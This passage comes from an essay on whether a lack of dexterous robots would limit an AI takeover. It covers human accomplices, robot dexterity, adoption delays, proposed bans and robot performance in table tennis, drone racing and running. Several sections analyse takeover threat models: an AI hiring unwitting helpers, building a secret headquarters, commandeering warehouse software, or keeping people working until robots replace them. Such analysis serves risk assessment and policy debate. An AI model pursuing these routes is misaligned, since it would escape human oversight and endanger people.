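These studies show that people will apply for work without knowing who wants it done or why, even when the task looks dubious, though they do not show an AI pursuing a hidden aim through hired workers. One listing that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as fraud drew 87 applications. They also found that seven simple screening rules would have caught 51 abusive listings with one false alarm, and that the site had no such screening.

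### Helpers who talk

Human accomplices are unreliable because they can change sides, confide in a friend or be arrested, and the risk of exposure grows with their number. If each helper had an independent 1% chance of exposing a plan, ten helpers would keep it secret about 90% of the time and 100 about 37% of the time, while 1,000 would almost certainly expose it.

Defenders of the view reply that most helpers need not know what they are helping with. Someone who rents out a building or delivers a parcel sees only an ordinary job. Hiding the purpose is harder when the job is more specialised, because an expert is more likely to recognise a dangerous request. Some people may also help knowingly, as Jonathan Gavalas did in the Miami case if the allegations are true. Yudkowsky and Soares largely avoid the problem by supposing that a superintelligence might need only two helpers, but their argument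 then depends on their claim about what such an AI could do.

A leak would not necessarily stop the plan either. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. But governments have put down many uprisings after an early warning, so the comparison also weakens his argument. Much depends on whether the AI systems already have a headquarters when the warning comes, because until then people can still switch off the servers.

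### What robots would change

If Karnofsky or Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a lack of robots would not protect people. A government that banned humanoids would not affect the first three steps. It would do more good by securing computer systems, checking who rents large numbers of servers and preventing misalignment.

Robots would still make a takeover easier to hide and quicker to carry out. In the example above, replacing 90 of the 100 helpers with robots would raise the chance of keeping the secret from 37% to about 90%, provided the robots did not expose it. An AI that hires people also has to wait for them to apply and travel, whereas a robot it already controls can start at once.

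Robots might matter most after an AI had defeated humanity. It would still need workers to maintain its power stations and chip factories, so killing everyone too early would shut it down as well. It could keep people at work or build up a robot workforce before it attacked, as the AIs in Karnofsky's headquarters might. A shortage of capable robots might therefore give people more time, but only for as long as the AI was willing to wait.

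## The view that the physical world holds machines back

Researchers disagree about how long robots will stay scarce and clumsy. Some expect the physical world to hold machines back for decades, however intelligent the software becomes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that computers stop working unless people maintain them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society is slow to adopt even excellent technology.

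### Computers that need human hands

Lee argued in his newsletter, Understanding AI, in 2023 that controlling the world takes not only intelligence but also workers, infrastructure and natural resources, which a rogue AI would lack at first. He added that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

If a storm brings down the power line that feeds a data centre, backup generators start, but somebody has to deliver more diesel before the tanks run dry, and a crew has to repair the line. An AI that had killed or driven away the people who do this work would soon lose its electricity.

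In the discussion below the essay, Lee responded to Holden Karnofsky's idea that AI systems could build a secret headquarters. He assumed the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked how it would turn them into an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet whoever ran it. Employees would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A deserted island would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small hidden workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concluded that governments would stop any such project long before it became dangerous.

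This is a good answer to a plan that starts from nothing, but it doesn't work as well if a government builds the protected site itself, as Karnofsky feared, or if companies hand over the machinery voluntarily. One reader objected that an AI could instead misuse systems that people already obey. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pack what the software tells them to, so an AI that took over the software could send goods wherever it liked. Lee replied that he couldn't see how an AI could get from there to taking over the world, but he agreed that people would be in trouble if they put a hostile AI in charge of everything.

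Waymo's driverless taxis show how much human help a successful robot can need. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes remote staff who advise the cars and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals. But they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Waymo had chosen some of this dependence as a precaution and was able to reduce it, and it responded by updating the cars to operate with less human confirmation.

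Lee's argument therefore describes a delay, because each of his examples is a job that needs people only until machines can do it. One example is already out of date. Narayanan noted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that driverless trucks, as well as cars, are now on the road.

An AI might also depend on people without being under their control, just as factory owners depend on their workers and still give them orders. Lee's argument therefore counts heavily against an early extermination but much less against a takeover.

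### What a video of a hand leaves out

Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then at a company that sold thousands of them to factories. His earlier company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the industry's most popular training method can't make a humanoid's hands as capable as a person's.

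He mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, two American companies that want humanoid robots to learn by watching people. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. The video shows where their fingers go, but not how hard they press or the slight slip that makes them press harder.

Brooks cites a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much touch matters. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly in the box, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long. She could still see the match and feel forces through her muscles, so the difference came from the loss of touch at her fingertips.

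A camera records none of the touch and force signals that a human hand produces. The hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, while others respond to indentation or stretched skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure length and tension.

Teleoperation supplies only a little more information. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, describes operators who repeat a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times while the robot records it. The operators usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses from published videos that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, because the operator can see how the cloth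 hangs, but not to fasten a shirt button.

Brooks explains the shortage of touch data by comparing it with speech. Telephone engineers spent much of the twentieth century learning which parts of a voice a listener needs. Speech-recognition software applies what they learned by cutting a recording into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and separating each into frequency bands before training begins. Cameras and writing did something similar for images and language. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to another hand. Developers therefore have no archive of touch to train on, and don't know which parts of the signal they need to keep.

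He also suspects robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then pull", and use touch to adjust it as they go.

One objection is that language models learned to write without seeing or touching anything, which Brooks admits surprised him. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from text and produce text, while video leaves out the forces that a robot's hand has to produce. A reader raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. She could not, for instance, find the right object in a bag by feel. When other readers suggested adding new kinds of sensor, he didn't object, because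 his argument is against relying on ordinary cameras alone.

A group led by Pulkit Agrawal at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. The system can record a movement together with what the robot's sensors detected. Brooks calls this a step beyond video, though a long way from human touch. If such recordings became cheap and plentiful, his main objection would be much weaker.

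Walking is a separate difficulty. A humanoid twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times as much energy to balance. If it falls, that energy goes into flailing metal legs. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Makers can build lighter robots, but those can't support an old person getting out of bed.

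### How long Brooks thinks it will take

In September 2025 Brooks predicted that it would take more than ten years for humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be used profitably. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had called robotics "a few-years-away problem" that March, according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that robot developers use, and Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

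Brooks's view has changed little since. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept his old forecast that dexterous hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He had still seen no solid demonstration of a robot helping an old person to wash, use the toilet or get into bed.

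Even Brooks, the best-known sceptic of humanoids, therefore expects a delay of perhaps 15 years rather than a permanent limit. The delay could also be shorter for the jobs that matter most to an AI. Brooks notes that shippers have adopted soft packaging partly because suction cups grip it well. The owner of a data centre could likewise redesign its racks so that a simple arm could replace a failed server, without needing a robot that can light a match. His argument is strong against the promise that humanoids will soon be able to do any human job, but it is less reassuring about machines working in places that people have rebuilt for them.

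### The arithmetic of reliability

Rachman and colleagues calculated that a robot that gets 99% of its movements right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Errors also accumulate within a single task. If each movement succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* movements without a mistake is *pⁿ*. For 100 movements at 99%, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per movement | Expected mistakes in 10,000 movements | Chance of 100 movements without a mistake |
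|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 99% |

A robot that seems nearly perfect at a single movement will therefore fail at almost two out of three long tasks. To cut the failure rate to one in ten, its developers have to eliminate 90% of its mistakes.

The calculation is too pessimistic for many real jobs because it assumes that every mistake ruins the task and that mistakes are unrelated. A robot that noticed and repaired nine out of ten errors would complete about 90% of its tasks, even if it made just as many errors as before. Mistakes also tend to cluster. A robot that fails mainly with transparent objects may clear a table of plates perfectly and then drop glass after glass.

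Proving that rare accidents are rare enough is harder. To be 95% confident that a robot injures someone in fewer than one in ten million movements, its maker would have to observe about 30 million movements without an injury. If each robot made 10,000 movements a day, this would take one robot more than eight years, or 1,000 robots three days. But the maker would have to put those 1,000 robots among people before knowing that they were safe.

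High standards also limit businesses more than attackers. A hospital can't use a nursing robot that drops one patient in a hundred, whereas a saboteur can accept many failures if one success is enough. Repeated failures would make a secret plan easier to discover, but this wouldn't matter in an open attack.

### Why good technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise the problem of testing among people in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing products that use it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing their habits to suit the products. A sudden advance in the first stage doesn't remove the delays in the others.

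Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. Both improved by practicing and using the resulting data to get better. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, because losing a chess game hurts nobody. The cars needed more than two decades, because developers could move them into harder traffic only after they had proved reliable in easier traffic. They call the difference between what a system can do and what it can do dependably the "capability-reliability gap".

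Other delays are unrelated to safety. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. The gains came once owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and learned to hire, train and organise workers differently. Much of the knowledge a business relies on is also unwritten, so a machine may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

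Brooks reaches a similar conclusion in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He estimates that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware longer. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars in the city. When a reader suggested that such cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". His reply is more a rule of thumb than an argument, because past technologies could not help develop their successors.

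In January 2026, Narayanan took a more careful position in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Kapoor, and warned against "false comfort" about robotics. He wrote that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox, and that it seems true largely because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision also looked very difficult until performance rose sharply around 2012. A breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow, but he expects its deployment to take a long time.

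Brooks uses the same history to argue the opposite, stressing the half century of research before 2012. The two accounts are compatible. Someone watching the field in 2010 would have seen decades of slow progress and had little way of knowing a breakthrough was two years away.

In July, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Persuasion that month, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the transformation to take decades. His evidence was that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers keeps growing because people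 still decide what to build and answer for the result.

The software example supports his claim about jobs better than it supports any claim about physical danger. It shows that companies keep people on even when machines can do much of the work. They do so because customers, managers and courts want somebody to be accountable, but that demand would not restrain an AI seizing control. Armies at war may also accept risks that a hospital or taxi company would refuse. And a takeover might require robots at only a few kinds of site, such as power stations and chip factories, so it could happen long before robots had spread through the whole economy.

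Narayanan and Kapoor don't present friction as a permanent barrier either. They expect the world they describe to take decades to arrive, and say they don't know what comes after it.

### Proposals to keep machines dependent

If people are safer while machines need them, one response is to keep machines dependent on them. A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning humanoids and any other robots that can do physical work only people can do today. The ban would protect jobs and ensure that computers still needed people to maintain them. Large, clumsy machines would remain legal, and the reader hoped these could destroy any dexterous robots a hostile state built.

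Another reader suggested a milder rule that would allow repair robots to operate only with a person on site, who might supervise up to ten of them. The first reader replied that an inspector can't easily tell whether a robot has a hidden wireless connection, but can see whether it has the dexterity of a human hand.

In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, Christopher Butler (2025) responds to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an arms race ends with machines exterminating people, by calling for an international treaty. The treaty would ban robot bodies for AI, keep AI out of aircraft, ships and military vehicles, and bar it from running power grids, water systems and nuclear plants. It would also put self-driving cars under special new rules. Butler would strictly regulate fixed factory robots as well, because they too could be dangerous outside human control.

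The first argument against such measures is that people would lose the benefits of robots. Brooks expects that most people now between 40 and 65 will find no care workers to look after them at the end of their lives. Robots can't yet fill the gap, but a ban would discourage anyone from developing ones that can. Road accidents kill about a million people a year, and Narayanan considers driverless cars already much safer than human drivers, so keeping them off the roads would lead to more deaths. If robots stay clumsy, a ban would sacrifice little but also give little protection. If they become very capable, society would give up a great deal by banning them, and governments will be tempted to make exceptions.

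Rivalry between states makes this worse. A country that kept dexterous robots out of its factories would fear losing trade and military strength to one that didn't, and China already installs more than half of the world's new factory robots. Clumsy machines might fail to defeat dexterous ones because of what the dexterous ones could build before the fighting started. A treaty would need inspectors whom all the main manufacturing countries accepted.

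Drafting the rule would be hard too. Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have wheels, one or three arms, and grippers or suction cups instead of hands. A ban based on human shape would not cover them, and one based on dexterity would need a test that designers couldn't evade.

Readers of Understanding AI pointed out that a ban would also leave open routes to power that need no robots, such as hiring or blackmailing people. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They favour regulating dangerous uses as they appear and making society better able to withstand accidents and attacks.

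Lee recommended that people avoid putting AI in control of weapons and key infrastructure, though he admitted that they might lack the foresight and discipline to do so. This is narrower than a ban on robots, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to check, and care homes could still use robots. But the owners of power stations and data centres would have to keep training and paying human repair crews even after machines could do the work more cheaply.

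## How machines fare against people in sport and racing

Brooks's case rests on tasks such as lighting a match, which robots still do badly. But between April 2025 and August 2026, machines beat professional table tennis players and champion drone pilots, and humanoids ran the half-marathon and the 100 metres faster than any person has. Sport is useful evidence because it has fixed rules and published scores. In table tennis and drone racing, the machine also faces a skilled opponent who is trying to win.

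### Ace against table tennis players

Sony's research company, Sony AI, built a robot arm called Ace that plays table tennis on a full-size court in Tokyo. The arm has eight joints, two that slide and six that turn. It ends in a racket and a small cup, which holds the ball for one-armed serves. Roboticists have worked on the game since 1983 and usually had to simplify the rules for their machines, but Ace plays by standard competition rules.

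In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, all with more than ten years' experience and appearances in regional or national championships. It won three of the matches, according to Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026). It also lost to two professionals from the Japanese league, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals.

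These results were a year old when *Nature* published them in April 2026, and Ace had improved a great deal in the meantime. In December 2025 it beat three of four opponents, losing only to a professional. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals who had never faced it before. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists the results, with each match played over the best of three games:

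| Player | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won–lost | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 3–0 | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February, 18 March | 3–1, then 2–0 | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0–3 | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 2–0 | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 3–0 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 25 March | 1–2 | Yes |
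| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 25 March | 1–1 | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 21 April | 2–0 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and 37 of the 53 games. The lack of external umpires in the earlier matches doesn't seem to have inflated Ace's results, since it won ten of those 14 matches and seven of the ten with external umpires.

Ace did much better against women, winning 13 of 14 matches, than against men, winning four of ten. Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight players', beat Ace in every match. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence. Her estimate for women is plausible, since Ace also beat Kihara, then 26th in the world, three times. Ranking it around 50th among men looks too generous, because none of the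 four men it played had ever ranked higher than 99th, and together they won most of their matches.

Spin may explain part of the difference. Sony AI found that Ace could hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but could not produce their highest spins. It also had difficulty returning spin. In the 2025 matches it returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to about 70 revolutions per second, but a hard-hit ball can exceed 160.

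Jacobs reports in *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans* that Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says professionals are also very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses. Ryuzaki's scores fit this if Sony AI lists the matches in the order of play, because Ryuzaki lost the first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won two in a row. Shiomi's scores don't fit, since she won one of four matches in February and lost both in March, after three weeks to think about what had gone wrong.

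### How Ace sees the ball

Nine cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second. Software finds the ball in several pictures taken at the same moment and calculates its position in three dimensions.

Measuring spin from successive pictures would be unreliable, because a ball that turns 160 times a second makes four-fifths of a turn between one picture and the next, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn in the opposite direction. Ace therefore also has three event-based sensors.

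An ordinary camera records every pixel at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has moved. In an event-based sensor, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes, within a fraction of a millisecond. The still background produces almost no data, so the computer can process the moving ball very quickly. Movable mirrors keep the ball in view, and software measures its spin by tracking the printed logo. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports up to 700 measurements a second. Even the fastest-spinning balls make less than a quarter of a turn between measurements, so the direction of spin is clear.

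### How Ace learned to play

The network that controls Ace's strokes learned entirely in simulation, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to prefer the actions that score well. For Ace, one round of practice works roughly like this:

1. The simulator sends a ball towards a virtual Ace, using recorded human shots as a starting point.
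2. The control network receives the kind of imperfect readings that real sensors would give it and moves the joints.
3. A second network, called the critic, estimates how well the rally is going. It has access to perfect information about the simulated ball, which no real sensor could provide.
4. The training program uses the critic's estimates to adjust the control network.

The critic is needed only for training, so the control network runs without it on the real court. The network needed no further training on the real arm. Dürr did not believe this would work until he saw the results.

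The network can use feedback to correct a stroke up to 1,000 times a second, faster than any person could. When a ball clips the net and changes direction, Ace adjusts its stroke mid-swing.

In a small case of the reality gap, the simulator's model of air resistance slowed very fast shots too much, so some smashes that landed on the simulated table flew past the real one. The team discovered this only after stronger opponents led both sides to hit harder.

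Most of the improvement between April 2025 and early 2026 came from retraining. Sony AI doubled the size of the control network, to about 4.5 million parameters, and made the critic eight times larger. It replaced a collection of separate networks with one that can play nine types of shot, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. It also added shots from the 2025 matches and later sessions with professionals to the training data. The engineers rewarded the network for moving early to where the ball would arrive, and searched for serves that would still work if the toss was slightly off.

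They changed the machine less. They made the base more than four kilograms lighter, gave two joints stronger motors, and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

Within a year, a team can turn a robot that loses to professionals into one that usually beats them. But the training depended on increasingly strong human opponents, because the developers learned from their shots what the simulator had missed. Ace will run out of such opponents if it reaches the top of the rankings.

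### What a fifth of a second is worth

Ace's total latency in the *Nature* matches was 20.2 milliseconds, compared with an elite player's reaction time of about 230 milliseconds. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* says that the ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, it crosses the 2.74-metre table in 137 milliseconds.

| | Ace | Elite player |
|---|---|---|
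| Delay before responding | 20 ms | 230 ms |
| Distance the ball travels in that time | 0.4 m | 4.6 m |
| Time left when the ball reaches the end of the table | 117 ms | None (93 ms too late) |

Players who waited to see the ball before responding would start to move after it had passed the end of the table. Standing two metres further back would give them 237 milliseconds, leaving only seven to play the shot after they reacted. Air resistance slows the ball, so players actually have slightly more time, but people still can't play at this speed by reaction alone. They have to predict the shot from the opponent's movements before the ball leaves the racket.

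People who play Ace lose some of the cues that normally make up for their slow reactions. Hirano said that it moves into position early, stops and then hits, so she could not tell where the ball would go. Mayuka Taira, another professional, told Sony AI that she could not sense which shots it struggled with, because it showed no reactions.

Human players also can't make Ace discouraged or nervous. Against a person, Hirano tries to press her advantage when she is ahead, because a discouraged opponent makes more mistakes. She also said that Ace made no errors at all in a steady rally, though its losses show that it does make errors.

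These results strongly support one premise in the case for fearing embodied AI, that a machine can act before a person beside it can respond, but only for a machine with excellent sensors in a place prepared for it. John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis in 1983, told the Associated Press that Sony AI had used "sledgehammer techniques" and that a player with two eyes could hardly compete with cameras all around the court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026).

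Sony AI also limited Ace by keeping its arm's speed and reach close to a skilled athlete's, so that it would have to win by playing well. Michael Spranger, the company's president, said that a superhuman table tennis machine would be easy to build, since it could suck in the ball and shoot it out faster than anyone could return it. Because of these limits, Ace's matches compare human and machine skill reasonably well but understate how fast a machine could be.

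Humanoids need the same kind of help. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, 12 teams entered a table tennis event in which the robots saw only through ten cameras mounted around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). The rallies with Ding, an Olympic champion, were a demonstration at the opening ceremony, so they are weak evidence of how such a robot would do in a match.

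### Drone racing without outside cameras

A racing drone needs to be able to fly using its own camera, because it can't always rely on cameras in the walls. Human pilots fly by "first-person view", wearing goggles that show the picture from a camera on the drone, and the AI drones in the Abu Dhabi races had a similar view. Researchers needed about ten years to reach this point. At a competition in 2016, the fastest autonomous drone flew at 0.6 metres a second, slower than a person walks. By 2019 the best had reached 9.2 metres a second.

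In 2022 Swift, a drone-racing system from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races, at speeds of around 22 metres a second. Its developers published the results in 2023. Swift carried its own cameras, but the team had trained part of its vision software using motion capture, which tracks a moving object precisely with fixed cameras. The races also took place on an indoor track under controlled conditions.

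The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League set a harder test in April 2025. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the event and their winning entry, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a sensor for acceleration and rotation. The organisers banned motion capture and any other outside help, and teams could not measure the track precisely. The course ran twice through 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide.

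Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* reports that the Delft drone first beat 13 other AI teams. The drone then faced three former world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither human opponent recorded a time. The fastest human time in the published results was 19.14 seconds, in a race between two people for third place.

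Neither the Delft drone nor its opponent recorded a time in the final, so although the Delft team won the tournament, that race isn't evidence that its drone was faster. The other AI entries in the knockout did poorly, and two of them failed to finish against people who took 23 and 24 seconds. Typical AI systems still crashed, so the Delft team's win shows only what the best one could do.

The winning system has two main parts. One network finds the gates in each picture, and software compares their corners with a stored map to work out the drone's position. A second, very small network turns the position and speed directly into commands for the four motors, 500 times a second. It learned to fly in simulation, over millions of attempts, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The developers varied the simulated drone's weight,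 air resistance and other properties so that the network would also cope with a real drone that differed from the simulated one.

Live Science also says, misleadingly, that the system had no preloaded map of the course. Bahnam and colleagues describe a flight plan that gives the positions of the gates. They also say that the vision software relies heavily on the gates being rectangular. People can adapt to a gate of another shape without practice.

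Faster flight was also less reliable. The most cautious version of the control network completed 38 of its 43 flights (88%), while a faster version, which won the time trial for AI drones, completed five of seven (71%). The system could not detect other aircraft. In a race between four AI drones, it took off first, flew much faster than the slowest drones, caught up with another drone and hit it.

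### How a person won the 2026 final

In the next season's final, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. The drone had set the fastest lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that Kim often let the AI drone lead in the opening heats, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. With the score tied at four heats each, he pushed harder from the start but stayed far enough behind to avoid the turbulence from the AI drone's propellers. The drone clipped a gate and could not recover, and Kim won.

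Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim won because he could regain control after a fall and the AI could not. The AI's drone also had trouble with unfamiliar lighting and with air disturbed by other drones. The disturbed air also affected Kim, who was nervous and said he could not even breathe during the flight. He still won, so a machine's lack of nerves does not guarantee that it will beat a person.

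Later races in Zurich dealt with one of these weaknesses. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that two drones hardly interact in a race if the faster one takes the lead and stays there. They trained their system in simulated races against a changing group of opponents, including older versions of itself and reckless drones that ignored all the others. Without specific instructions, it learned to block other drones, overtake, and hold back when overtaking was unsafe.

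The team then raced it against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss champion, using identical 220-gram drones. In solo flights, the AI's best time for three laps was 16.065 seconds and Schaepper's was 17.109. The AI finished all five one-on-one races, while Schaepper crashed so often that he completed only 53% of the course on average. When he raced against three AI drones at once, they completed 92% of the course on average and he completed 58%. An AI drone won every race. Schaepper finished ahead of any of them only once, when two collided and he came second.

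Schaepper completed all ten of his solo flights without a crash, so the pressure of the race probably caused much of the difference. He was usually behind and took bigger risks to catch up. The AI drones kept the same safety margins whatever their position.

Motion capture gave the AI drones their own positions and the position and speed of every competitor, whereas Schaepper had only the view from his drone. The Zurich races therefore show that the AI can learn to race among other aircraft once it knows where they are, but not that it would have beaten Kim in Abu Dhabi. Crowded races remained a problem, and in simulations with eight copies of the system, the average drone completed only 56% of the course.

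### Humanoids that outrun people

Two-legged running has improved even faster. On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a humanoid made by the Chinese electronics company Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in March, was 57 minutes 20 seconds. Tiangong, the robot that won the first such race in 2025, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

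Lightning averaged about 7.0 metres a second over the half-marathon's 21,097.5 metres, compared with 6.1 for Kiplimo. The winning robot's speed had more than tripled in one year, from Tiangong's 2.2 metres a second, which is a slow jog.

The field improved as well. Only six teams finished in 2025, and people had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). More than 100 teams entered in 2026, and about 40% of the robots navigated on their own. To encourage this, the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. The rule decided the race, because another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds under remote control, but the penalty raised its time to almost 58 minutes.

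That robot had also run into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people had to help it up. The Straits Times' *Droids ran a half-marathon this weekend in record time* (2026) describes others that tripped over kerbs, smoked from overheating or left the course when a buggy passed. Teams could change batteries at set points. The robots started at least 30 seconds apart, and human runners used a separate course alongside.

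Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi credited the success to the robot's 95-centimetre legs and its liquid cooling, which are both improvements to the body. Running on a road also involves repeating nearly the same movement thousands of times, with no opponent trying to disrupt it. The race is good evidence that motors, cooling and balance have improved, but much weaker evidence about how well robots cope with people.

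At the humanoid games in Beijing in August, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, and cleared 2.88 metres in a high jump demonstration, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

An ordinary person could not outrun such a machine on a flat road. Someone who finishes a half-marathon in two hours averages 2.9 metres a second. At its half-marathon pace, Lightning would cover the three metres that Brooks recommends as a safe distance in less than half a second. But a person being chased could leave the road for rougher ground, where the robot might trip. The robots that tripped in April had faced no obstacle more difficult than a kerb.

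### Opponents who have to follow the rules

Nobody in these contests was allowed to attack the machine. Hirano could not cover Ace's cameras or cut its power, and Kim could not shine a lamp at the drone. In a real struggle, people would try such things first. Ace would be especially easy to defeat because it depends on sensors around the court and can't leave the court, so its opponent could walk out of the room.

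The drones and runners already had trouble with accidental disturbances, such as a change in the light or a passing buggy. Deliberate interference would probably disrupt them more, but developers can train against it. The Delft drone's software filtered out bad images so well that the drone once completed the course with half of its images corrupted by electrical interference from its own hardware. No contest has tested how well such measures would work against a person who kept looking for new weaknesses.

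The rules also protect people. Ace's early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses, and Sony AI removed some of this equipment only after safety certification. The Beijing organisers kept robots and human runners apart. A hostile machine would not have to follow these limits, and it would mostly face people much slower than Kiplimo or Hirano.

None of the three contests required the sense of touch that Brooks considers essential for dexterity, so a machine could win at all three sports and still be unable to fasten a button. Ace doesn't have to grip a racket because the racket is part of its arm, and a drone has to avoid touching anything.

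Each machine can also do only the one task its developers built it for. Ace could not fetch a ball that rolled out of the court, and Lightning cannot return a serve. Sony AI took about five years to bring Ace, with its purpose-built arm, to its first matches against professionals. If every physical skill took this much work, people would usually have warning that machines were catching up. A general-purpose model that learned many skills at once would remove much of that warning, but it would also have to be fast enough to use them.

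## How well general-purpose AI can run a robot

Ace and the racing drones are fast because their developers trained each of them for one job. The models that write software and prove theorems have much broader abilities, but nobody designed them to move anything. Such a model can control a robot in two ways. It can write programs for, or send simple commands to, a robot whose existing software works its motors, or developers can train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements itself.

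### Project Fetch

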